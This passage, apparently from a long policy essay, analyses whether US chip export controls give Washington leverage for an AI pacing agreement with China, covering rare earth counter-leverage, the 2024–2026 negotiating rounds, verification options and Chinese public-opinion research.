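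Each country may also want to test the other's models without seeing how they work. Protected areas on recent Nvidia chips can run only code that both sides have approved and hide the model and the test questions from the machine's operator. According to Ansari, this has not worked across several chips at once, and the largest models need many. Both model tests and partial re-runs would be simpler in a neutral data centre, but each side would need to trust the hardware there.

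The United States and China could begin a joint trial of verification methods before any treaty is in place. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare their methods of estimating its size. Two years later, the countries ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they had signed in 1974. An AI version might use a few thousand American and Chinese chips in a third country. Each side would take a turn trying to hide a training run while the other looked for it. Neither would have to expose a frontier model, and both would learn which methods failed.

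These methods would become available at very different times. Inspectors with cameras could start as soon as the governments agreed, and software location checks could follow soon afterwards. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip records would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would then take four years to spread. If work began now, these chips would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. By then American leverage from withholding chips may have faded, so Washington may have to negotiate before the best verification hardware exists.

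Scher and Thiergart conclude that physical access can often make up for missing technology. An agreement in this decade would therefore depend on inspectors who could enter data centres in both countries, count the chips and question the staff. The closest thing the export controls have produced so far is visits by American officials to Chinese buyers to check shipments.

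## China's counter-leverage and what the controls have bought so far

When Beijing let American officials visit Chinese buyers and BIS took those firms off its warning list, each side got something it had asked for. Later bargaining has been less straightforward, partly because China now has powerful export controls of its own. Since 2025 Washington has loosened some technology restrictions in exchange for rare earths, trade peace and a share of chip revenue. Its agreements with Beijing on AI were separate and required little of either side.

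### What China can withhold

China's strongest counter-leverage is its dominance in rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, lasers, jet engines and chipmaking equipment. The ores are fairly common, but separating the metals is difficult and polluting, and most other countries left the work to China. S&P Global (2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China did 61 percent of the world's mining of key rare earths and 91 percent of the refining in 2024.

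In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Licensing suits bargaining better than a ban because officials can approve a carmaker's order, delay a defence contractor's, and change the pace of approvals from month to month without announcing anything. They also learn from the applications which foreign companies depend on which metals.

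China's rare earth restrictions do damage much faster than US chip controls. A Chinese lab that can't get new chips can keep using its old ones, and the shortage shows up months later as a weaker model, but a car factory has to stop when it runs out of rare earth magnets. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 for this reason. China therefore has more leverage in a confrontation that lasts weeks. Its advantage shrinks over several years because other countries can build refineries, and the Pentagon has already bought a stake in the main American rare earth producer to speed this up.

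China can also refuse to buy American goods. It stopped purchasing American soybeans for several months in 2025, which hurt farmers whose votes the administration wanted. In 2023 it barred Micron's memory chips from critical infrastructure, which showed that it would shut out an American chipmaker. Nvidia had $17 billion in revenue from China in the financial year that ended in January 2025, so it has had good reason to lobby for looser controls.

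Antitrust cases are a more targeted tool. China's market regulator opened one against Nvidia in December 2024, a week after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. The case concerned Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox, which China had approved in 2020 on the condition, among others, that Nvidia keep supplying its chips to Chinese customers. American export controls partly forbid this. In September 2025, while trade negotiators were meeting in Madrid, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. It opened a case against Qualcomm the following month.

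In the worked example, the controls left fallbacks of 45 for the United States and 15 for China, and splitting the gains from a deal evenly gave China 35. Suppose China responds by withholding rare earths, which lowers the US fallback by 15, to 30, and its own by 5, to 10. An even split then gives China 40. The room for a deal grows from 40 to 60, since both sides are worse off without one. In this model, counter-leverage gets China better terms without making an agreement less likely.

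China's counter-leverage can still use up the American leverage. If the two governments trade chips for magnets, the fallbacks go back to 35 each, and Washington enters any later AI talks with no more leverage than if it had never imposed the controls. Something like this happened on a smaller scale in 2025.

### The talks of 2024

The table lists the main rounds of bargaining since 2024. The last column counts only limits on how either country develops or uses AI.

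| Round | What Washington did with its controls | What it got | Limits on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Kept them | An exchange of views | None |
| November 2024, Lima | Kept them | A joint statement | Humans control nuclear use |
| July and August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Rare earth magnets and a promised 15% of revenue | None |
| October 2025, Busan | Suspended the affiliates rule | A pause in new rare earth controls, an end to chip probes | None |
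| December 2025 | Allowed H200 sales | A promised 25% of revenue | None |
| May 2026, Beijing | Did not discuss them | Purchases, a rare earth promise, plans for AI talks | None |
| September 2026, Washington | Announced no change | A two-month truce extension, an AI incident channel | None |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Tightened them three days earlier | An understanding on military AI | Humans involved in major military action |

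The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House, who later joined Anthropic. China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift into politics and trade. The Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over technology controls, and they neither offered relief nor asked China to slow down.

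Beijing cared enough about the controls to raise them at a meeting on another subject. Washington had something China wanted and had decided not to trade it. This fits poorly with Mark Beall's explanation that the 2024 talks failed because the Biden administration lacked leverage.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the only limit on AI that Beijing publicly accepted during the Biden years, but it involved little bargaining. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country's policy depended on the other's. Each had its own reasons for keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce the position.

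The statement also did not calm the dispute over technology. BIS imposed the memory controls 16 days later. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day, and the Nvidia case followed within a week.

### Chips for magnets

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which amounted to a ban. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. By then China's rare earth licensing had begun to hurt. In late May Washington added new restrictions, including one on the software that engineers use to design chips. After the two sides met in London in June, China agreed to speed up its rare earth licences, and Washington lifted the software restriction in early July, about five weeks after imposing it. The restriction worked as a bargaining chip because few American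 officials had wanted to keep it for its own sake.

In mid-July, Nvidia announced that Washington would again license sales of the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had included the chip in the trade deal alongside the magnets, and Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip. This is the clearest evidence so far that Beijing will make concessions in exchange for relief from American technology controls.

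But in return, Beijing eased a restriction that it had introduced only that April. Washington gave up part of its controls to regain something it already had at the start of the year. For the leverage argument to work, China would have to make a harder concession and give up progress in AI that it would otherwise have made.

In August Trump required 15 percent of H20 revenue in return for the export licences, an arrangement Bessent called a beta test. It had legal problems, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the main export control law forbids charging fees for licence applications. It also raised hardly any money. Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October, 15 percent of which would be about $7.5 million.

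The conflict escalated again on 29 September, when BIS published the affiliates rule. It extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on the list, which would have immediately restricted thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced export licence requirements for five more rare earths. It also claimed control over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, much as the United States claims control over foreign goods made with American technology. Exporters would have needed case-by-case approval for rare earths used in the most advanced chips or in AI research with potential military uses. This gave China a way to threaten the supply chain for American AI, although no one knows how strictly it would have enforced the rule.

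Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, then met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China agreed to suspend the October controls for a year, and the United States agreed to suspend the affiliates rule for the same period and cut some tariffs. According to Fortune (2025), China also promised to drop its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain and to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite for American users and their suppliers.

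Washington also cut tariffs in the same deal, so it is impossible to say how much the affiliates rule achieved by itself. Each government mainly gave up measures about a month old or less, and both returned roughly to their September positions. The published terms cover fentanyl, minerals, soybeans and shipping, but include no restraint on AI.

China also delivered less than Washington had advertised. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says that China would effectively eliminate its "current and proposed" rare earth controls. But BusinessWorld's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) reports that more than six months later, the controls of April 2025 were still tightly restricting some metals. Yttrium and scandium, which matter for defence, aerospace and chipmaking, were the hardest to get.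 Each side evidently has doubts about whether the other will deliver relief.

In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200 and said that the United States would receive 25 percent. The government later found that it could get around the ban on export taxes by collecting the money as an import duty when the chips pass through the United States from Taiwan for testing. Trump said that he had informed Xi and that Xi had responded positively, but he did not mention asking Xi for anything. The approval was the largest relaxation of the chip controls since 2022, and it was more a concession to Nvidia than a trade with China.

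### Three summits and an alert channel

By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, AI was back on the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander trace this to Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model five weeks earlier. Bessent said after the summit that the two countries would set up a best-practices protocol to keep terrorists and other non-state actors from getting the most capable models. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an official dialogue.

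The rest of the summit was about trade. Asia Times (2026) lists Chinese commitments on soybeans, energy and aircraft. The White House also announced that China would address shortages of rare earths, but the Chinese commerce ministry's summary did not mention them, according to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026). An analyst quoted by S&P Global inferred from the American wording that China would keep its licensing system. Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reports that the US trade representative said chip export controls had not come up.

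The first session of the AI dialogue took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that the dialogue was part of the trade mechanism. This arrangement runs against the advice of MacCarthy and Schonander, who wanted a modest exchange between technical experts, with no concessions from either side and no discussion of export controls. Including AI in the trade talks makes it easier, in principle, to exchange chips for restraint, since the officials who handle tariffs and minerals are already taking part. It also makes it easier to give up on AI safety in return for trade gains such as soybean orders.

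When Xi came to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, compared in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The leaders extended the trade truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) notes that American officials complained that rare earth deliveries were still falling short.

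A warning channel could matter a great deal in an emergency, but so far it commits neither government to much. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If each side decides for itself which incidents are serious enough to report, it can leave out embarrassing ones.

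The dialogue's next round was supposed to fill in such details in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, published a likely agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* after speaking to people close to the Chinese negotiators. The two sides might agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them doesn't. The likely agenda also included bringing more countries into AI governance. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

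It is unconfirmed whether this round took place. On 24 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin published an essay by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should cover next, and its caption still described the session as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was not a working session on reporting deadlines.

Trump and Xi's main result in Shenzhen was an understanding on military AI. Bessent at first described it as keeping humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he then said no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The second version is much weaker, because probably no government plans to start a major operation without human involvement. It would still permit a drone to choose its own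 targets after a general had ordered the attack. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but had not discussed what that meant. The leaders made no breakthrough on chips or rare earths. BIS had announced its restrictions on remote access three days earlier. The timing is weak evidence that tightening controls does not always rule out agreement with Beijing, though this agreement was an easy one to reach.

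### Who was asking for restraint

In public at the 2026 summits, Xi favored cooperation on AI safety and Trump resisted limits, the reverse of what the leverage argument usually assumes. Before the Washington summit ended, Xi told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi again called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology.

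There is not enough evidence to conclude that Xi is ready to sign a pacing agreement. Preventing misuse does not require China to train smaller models or buy fewer chips, and a country that is behind loses little by calling for rules that would mostly bind the leader. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), an article on the September talks, focuses on how American officials also talked more about safety in private than Trump did in public. But leverage is only useful to a government that has a demand. If Beijing had offered to slow down in exchange for chips in 2026, Trump might well have refused, since the deal would also have slowed American companies.

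### Why licensed chips did not reach China

The H200 decision should have shown how much Beijing wanted American chips. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. If they had all bought the maximum, China would have gained about 750,000 chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so this would have added about 16 percent to the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that IFP says Chinese firms can use. It would also have nearly matched the total computing power of the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

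Very few H200s arrived in China. An American trade official said roughly the same in July about shipments to China and Hong Kong combined. In September Chinese customs was still blocking the chips, according to Stan, and in November Bessent said he had seen "a paucity of orders" from China. The American conditions, which include laboratory tests, screening of remote users and the 25 percent duty, make an H200 slower to get and more expensive, but they don't explain why Chinese customs officers would stop a chip that a Chinese company had been willing to pay for.

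Bessent's explanation is that China wants to build its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. This fits Beijing's behaviour since 2025, when regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20's security and told companies to buy Chinese. Huawei needs customers to improve, and 750,000 Nvidia chips would take many of them away. If he is right, Beijing is deliberately accepting slower AI progress now to help its chip industry, and an offer of more chips will have little influence on it.

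Beijing could also be turning down the H200 as a bargaining tactic, to convince Washington that it can bear the shortage and to get a better offer, perhaps the newer Blackwell chips. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the refusal, like the claims that the controls are futile, reflects confidence or is a bluff.

Another possibility is that Chinese companies had little need for the H200 while they could rent better chips abroad. Until this November, they could legally use Blackwell chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and those chips never had to pass through Chinese customs. If this was an important reason, demand for the H200 should rise in 2027 as the new rule cuts off the rentals. If Chinese customs keeps blocking the H200 even then, Beijing is probably so committed to self-reliance that finished chips would provide little bargaining leverage.

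The refusal also undercut the revenue deals. Sales of 750,000 H200s at an assumed $30,000 each would have brought the US Treasury about $5.6 billion. It received almost none of that money, even though Washington had loosened a control it had described as vital to national security.

### Leverage spent and leverage kept

Supporters of the leverage argument can fairly say that no American government has offered looser chip controls in exchange for limits on AI development. The Biden administration discussed AI with Beijing but refused to trade the controls, and the Trump administration traded some of them for other things. The lack of an AI deal therefore doesn't show that Beijing would have rejected one, and the H20 episode shows that it does sometimes bargain for relief from the controls.

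The accords that the two governments did reach, however, are weak evidence for the supporters' case. Washington did not relax the controls to get the nuclear statement, the incident channel or the understanding on military AI. The controls may have helped indirectly by making Beijing more interested in talking, and Beall's conversations in Beijing offer a little support for this. But both sides had reason to want these agreements anyway, and the AI talks resumed after Anthropic announced Mythos rather than after a change in export policy.

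Critics reply that a government that so readily uses its leverage for other aims will not have it available for AI. They can cite considerable evidence from 2025, and Trump's fondness for deals is only part of the problem. A magnet shortage closes factories within weeks, and the affected workers, shareholders and members of Congress know whom to call. The benefits of slower AI development are spread over everyone and may take years to appear. Any president forced to choose will feel more pressure to get the magnets, and China can force that choice at any time by slowing its export licences.

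The critics' case is weaker on how much leverage is gone. Washington still withholds Nvidia's best chips, high-bandwidth memory and the most advanced chipmaking tools, which matter far more than the H20 did. It can also bring back the affiliates rule or stop issuing H200 licences. Bessent says the H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy, after what he calls a "very firm line" from Trump. In November the administration tightened the controls during a trade truce, days before a summit. It is unlikely to have done so if China's rare earths had thoroughly intimidated it.

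Washington's losses are harder to measure. Before 2025, American officials could say that the chip controls were a matter of security and not negotiable. Beijing now knows that some of them are negotiable, and roughly what Washington will accept in return. That could help a future president who wants to trade, because a government that has eased controls before can more credibly offer to do it again. But it also gives China a reason to hold out for a deal that requires less of it, since it might win the same relief by releasing a few more shipments of yttrium instead of slowing its AI development.

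A small trade could test the argument at low risk. Washington might take one Chinese company off the Entity List if Beijing accepted binding deadlines for reporting AI incidents that also applied to the United States. If China refused even that, a pacing deal would look unlikely. Trump and Xi could discuss such a trade in mid-December, when they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, less than a month before the truce expires. According to AsiaOne, tariff cuts and the future of the truce were left for that meeting.

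## Whether coercion hardens China against an agreement

Even a small trade, such as taking one company off the Entity List in return for firm reporting deadlines, would require Beijing to concede something while American pressure continued. Critics think that four years of controls have made it less willing to make such a concession. Their objection usually combines three separate claims. Pressure may raise China's resolve, because a government that yields looks weak and invites further demands. It may also speed up China's self-reliance programme, which would improve China's alternative to an agreement. And it may make American proposals about AI safety look like attempts to contain China.

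These claims can be true or false independently of each other. A government can be furious or calm whether it depends on foreign chips or is nearly self-sufficient. It may also believe that AI is dangerous but refuse to discuss the danger with a country it suspects of wanting to keep it in second place.

### Why rivals concede less

The United Nations sanctions imposed in 1990 cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product. Experts had expected them to work, but Iraq stayed in Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove it out. In 1991, the United States put much milder pressure on Israel, holding back $10 billion in loan guarantees to make it stop building settlements in the occupied territories. The Israeli government lost an election over this, and its successor agreed to a freeze.

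*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) attributes the difference between rivals and allies to how many future disputes each expects with the sender. A target that expects more disputes worries that conceding now will weaken its position in the next one and give it a reputation for giving in. An ally expects few such disputes and can focus on the immediate costs. Rivals are therefore quicker to sanction each other but gain less from doing so.

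Drezner expects even a rival to make moderate concessions when sanctions hurt it far more than they hurt the sender, and minor ones when the difference is small. The chip controls once seemed to hurt China far more than the United States, but China's rare earth licensing has increased the harm to the United States and narrowed the difference. Beijing's one clear concession in exchange for relief on chips, faster rare earth licences, was minor.

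In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) argues that most successful coercion ends before anyone imposes a sanction, because a target that is going to give in does better to do so when threatened. Studies that count only imposed sanctions therefore understate how well coercion works. Sanctions already in force are disproportionately the ones that targets have decided to endure. This argument applies only loosely to the chip controls, since Washington never made a demand that China could have met beforehand.

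### Anger, pride and money

Drezner treats targets as calculating, but people may also resist because they resent the pressure itself. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) tested this in *Coercion and Provocation* on Americans recruited online, who read about a confrontation between American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. The share willing to use force to back American claims was 40 percent in the control group and 64 percent in the group that read about an attack on American forces.

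People may also infer from an attack that the attacker is more aggressive than they had thought. To remove that influence, the researchers described two planes flying dangerously close and varied only whether they happened to collide and kill the American pilot. The collision still made respondents favour more escalation and accept higher economic costs. When a pilot instead died in a storm on a routine patrol, resolve did not rise on any measure. So people seem to react to harm caused by a rival rather than to loss itself. But chip controls kill nobody and the respondents were American, so the 24-point rise is weak evidence of how large any Chinese reaction would be.

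Surveys in China are more directly relevant. Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three online experiments with about 3,000 people each. They reminded a random subset of participants that the United States had raised its trade barriers, then asked all participants what China should do about its own.

| Survey | Situation | Favoured higher barriers, no reminder | Favoured higher barriers, after reminder |
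|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Truce in the trade war | 13% | 26% |
| July–August 2019 | After new tariffs and the listing of Huawei | 53% | 68% |
| April–May 2021 | Biden had kept the tariffs | 52% | 70% |

The one- or two-sentence reminder raised the protectionist share by 13 to 18 points. Real events seem to have had a much larger effect. Between the first two surveys, Trump raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods and put Huawei on the Entity List, and the protectionist share among people who got no reminder quadrupled. It was just as high two years later, although the conflict had not escalated again in the months before. The comparison is loose, because each survey had different respondents and a pandemic came in between, but it suggests that this kind of hardening lasts.

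In Steinberg and Tan's parallel experiments on technology, respondents who read about American restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely to favour cooperating with foreign firms. In the trade experiments, most of the reaction was a turn against open trade in general, and only a small part was a wish to hit back at the United States. In the second survey, some respondents also read that retaliation would break World Trade Organization rules, and this undid more than half of the reminder's effect. An AI agreement might similarly be politically easier for Beijing to accept if it looked like a common rule instead of an American demand.

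Another experiment suggests that people will make small sacrifices for the national effort. *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* reports that reminders of the technology conflict, including American sanctions on Chinese companies, made internet users more willing to share their data with private companies, probably out of nationalism.

The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports a survey of 2,506 adults in late 2025. Asked for the best response to continued American chip restrictions, 40 percent chose limiting rare earth exports, 35 percent chose investing more in Chinese chipmaking, 21 percent chose getting around the restrictions through third countries, and 4 percent chose negotiation. The low figure for negotiation does not necessarily show hostility to diplomacy, because the answers add up to 100 percent,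 so respondents were apparently picking only one option. Most respondents (57 percent) expected the two countries to reach a balanced trade agreement, and only 5 percent expected China to make great concessions. They seem to have wanted a deal between equals, which they did not think of as giving in.

During the trade war, Yue (2021), in *Harnessing the Masses*, measured how much Chinese internet users' approval depended on their government looking tough and how much it depended on the economy. Respondents read about one of several possible outcomes. In some, China made concessions and the United States dropped its new tariffs, while in others China stood firm and the tariffs stayed. The respondents then rated how tough their government had looked, what the outcome meant for the economy and how satisfied they were. Standing firm raised approval by making China look resolute but lowered it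 by hurting the economy. In August 2018, the economic effect was at most a fifth as large as the effect of reputation. By January 2019, after the tariffs had risen, it was about half as large, and among people friendlier to the United States the two were almost equal.

Chinese respondents became more willing to compromise as the conflict continued and its costs became clearer, which gives some support to the case for pressure. Even then, most still cared more about looking tough.

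Chinese leaders would negotiate any AI treaty, and they have some control over how a compromise looks to the public. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) asked about a hypothetical conflict with Japan and found that leaders might calm the public by appealing to China's peaceful identity, accepting United Nations mediation or stressing the economic cost of war. They also found that American military threats might make people more hostile. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that Chinese leaders who denounce a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. Each official denunciation of the chip controls may therefore make it slightly harder for Xi to sign an agreement later.

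### When hardening outweighs the gains

The worked example can show how much China's position could harden before the leverage argument fails. With the controls, the fallbacks were 45 for the United States and 15 for China, which left room of 40 for a deal. Without them, the room was 30. Suppose that agreeing under pressure makes a deal worth *h* less to China, because it loses reputation and expects further demands. China will then refuse any share below 15 + *h*. The United States can still offer at most 55, so the room shrinks to 40 − *h*.

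| Situation | Lowest share China accepts | Room for a deal | US share at an even split of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 35 | 30 | 50 |
| Controls, yielding costs nothing | 15 | 40 | 65 |
| Controls, yielding costs 10 | 25 | 30 | 60 |
| Controls, yielding costs 20 | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| Controls, yielding costs 30 | 45 | 10 | 50 |
| Controls, yielding costs 40 | 55 | 0 | 45 |

If China loses more than 10 by yielding, the controls leave less room for a deal than no controls would. Between 10 and 30, they make a deal harder to reach but would still get Washington better terms if it reached one. Above 40, no deal is possible. In the 10 to 30 range, two Americans who agree on every fact could still disagree about the controls if one cared mostly about the terms and the other mostly about avoiding a catastrophe.

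Hardening also means that China must trust Washington more before it accepts a deal. When yielding itself did China no harm, China had to see at least a one-in-three chance that Washington would keep its promise of relief. If yielding leaves China worse off by 10 whether or not Washington keeps its word, China must see at least a two-in-three chance to accept the same offer.

Yue's results allow a very rough guess at the actual reputational damage from yielding. In January 2019, the economic benefit of backing down offset only about half of the damage to China's reputation. In the example, the controls cost China 20. If relief from them offset the same share, the reputational damage would be 40, and a deal would be just out of reach. Based on the answers of respondents friendlier to the United States, the damage would be about 20, and half of the original room for a deal would remain.

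This guess is probably too high for a pacing agreement. In Yue's scenarios, China made all the concessions and the United States only stopped its tariffs. A pacing agreement would require American companies to slow down too. Washington has also never publicly demanded that China slow its AI development, so Beijing could agree to do so without appearing to obey. Xi has called for cooperation on AI safety at several summits and could present the agreement as his own achievement.

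A better estimate would have to come from people closer to the decision. Researchers could show a draft treaty to Chinese policy scholars and former officials, and randomly vary whether Washington had demanded it under threat, whether a United Nations body had proposed it, and how much relief it included. Any extra relief the respondents wanted when the treaty came with a threat would be a direct measure of *h*. Serving officials would be unlikely to answer candidly, but American participants in private talks could at least compare what their Chinese counterparts asked for before and after each new restriction.

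### Did the controls create China's chip drive?

The Chinese government was trying to build an independent chip industry long before October 2022. In 2014 it issued national guidelines for the industry and set up an investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, that raised about $20 billion in its first round. The following year it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that included replacing foreign chips. CXMT and Cambricon were both founded in 2016, and Huawei launched its first large chip for training AI in 2019.

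But American pressure had also begun before 2022. In April 2018 Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American parts and nearly put it out of business, and a year later Washington restricted Huawei. Steinberg and Tan quote Xi as saying in 2018 that rising protectionism was "forcing us to adopt a self-reliant approach". Xi already favoured self-reliance, though, so he would have had reason to blame Washington for it in any case.

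If the controls of 2022 had transformed the programme, Chinese chipmaking should have grown faster afterwards. There is little sign of that in the annual reports of Naura, China's largest maker of chipmaking tools, whose sales grew by about 55 percent a year from 2019 to 2021 and about 45 percent a year from 2021 to 2024. Fast growth is harder to sustain in a larger company, so the controls may have kept the rate from falling further. Still, the rapid growth had begun well before BIS issued the main rules.

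The controls had a clearer effect on customers. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. Huang wanted permission to sell more chips and may have overstated the drop, but there is little doubt that the share fell. Chinese labs that would once have ignored Huawei's chips now had to use some of them and put up with their faulty software. Critics had predicted in 2022 that this kind of use would help Chinese designers improve.

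Although the ban on finished chips sends customers to Huawei, the controls on chipmaking tools and memory keep it from making enough chips to serve them. Supporters of the controls can therefore accept the critics' point about customers and still believe that China would have more compute without the controls, because its labs would have bought Nvidia's chips and its factories would have bought better machines. Chhabra even told senators that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough. Supporters are probably right about the amount of compute, since it is hard to see how Huawei's extra customers could have made up for the chips and lithography machines China could not buy.

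The controls may have reduced China's compute while also lowering the value of relief. AI Central reports that by January 2026, Shanghai and other cities had begun requiring state-owned data centres to get more than half of their chips from Chinese makers, and SMIC was spending $5.8 billion to take full control of its Beijing subsidiary. When Washington offered the H200 that month, the Chinese government had already committed to replacing such hardware. City officials will not drop their purchasing rules just because an American president changes licence policy.

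China can also adapt in ways that don't involve chips. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, argues that more American pressure on Chinese models would lead China to stop trying to catch up with closed American models and instead build a worldwide ecosystem around open ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Open models would complicate a pacing agreement because neither government could recall weights that people around the world had already downloaded.

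### How China received the call to slow down

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 combined a plan for slowing AI with a request to keep chips and chipmaking tools from China. Within two days, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). A separate Global Times report, carried by People's Daily Online as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), attributed the proposed curbs to commercial motives.

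Stan summarises what the three researchers in that report said. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, called the proposal hostile and groundless, and noted that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation on pacing while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, observed that Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's products. Liu Shaoshan, who heads robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

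The Chinese government's own response is unclear. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. But Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry used almost the same words about American accusations of distillation on 9 September, three days before the essay came out. Global Times may have reused that earlier statement, in which case the ministry had not commented on pacing.

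Chinese writers had objected to Anthropic before. In May, when Trump visited Beijing, Science and Technology Daily (2026) called the company's *2028* paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because it urged tougher measures instead of dialogue. In an article on *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance asked what commercial and political interests lay behind Anthropic's positions and compared AI companies' safety claims with those interests.

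State newspapers choose whom to quote, so none of this proves what Xi thinks. But the quoted experts did not dismiss the danger. One of them says in another Global Times article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), that no winner could escape the risks of AI and that cooperation is the only way forward. Xiao writes in her own name in *Beyond the AI race* that leading AI nations should turn competition into cooperation, and she notes China's support for a central United Nations role. The experts objected mainly to an arrangement that the United States would run and benefit from.

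An older experiment suggests why an American request for a policy change can discredit that change in China. Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg (2020), in *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, surveyed Chinese internet users about American threats over China's currency policy. They tested several explanations for why threats might reduce support for changing the policy, including offended national identity. The best-supported explanation was that people took the threats as a sign that the change would probably benefit the United States. Chinese readers of Amodei's essay would not need to infer such a motive, because he says he wants to preserve the American lead.

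The suspicion also appears outside state media. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, that went viral the day after the essay came out. Liu expects AI to match his own specialised coding within a year, and he compares his work to a cruel arms race. He keeps going because he thinks other companies would build the same thing anyway. He also fears a future in which a few companies control the best AI, and he particularly does not want Anthropic in charge. Someone with Liu's views might welcome a slowdown that everyone joined, but would want someone other than Anthropic to propose it.

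AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. The next day, AI Era, an influential Chinese technology account, published a faithful and earnest summary that described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", even though the essay opposed selling chips to China and treated the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. A Western author can therefore support the controls and still get a serious hearing in China, at least from the technology media.

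### The critics inside AI safety

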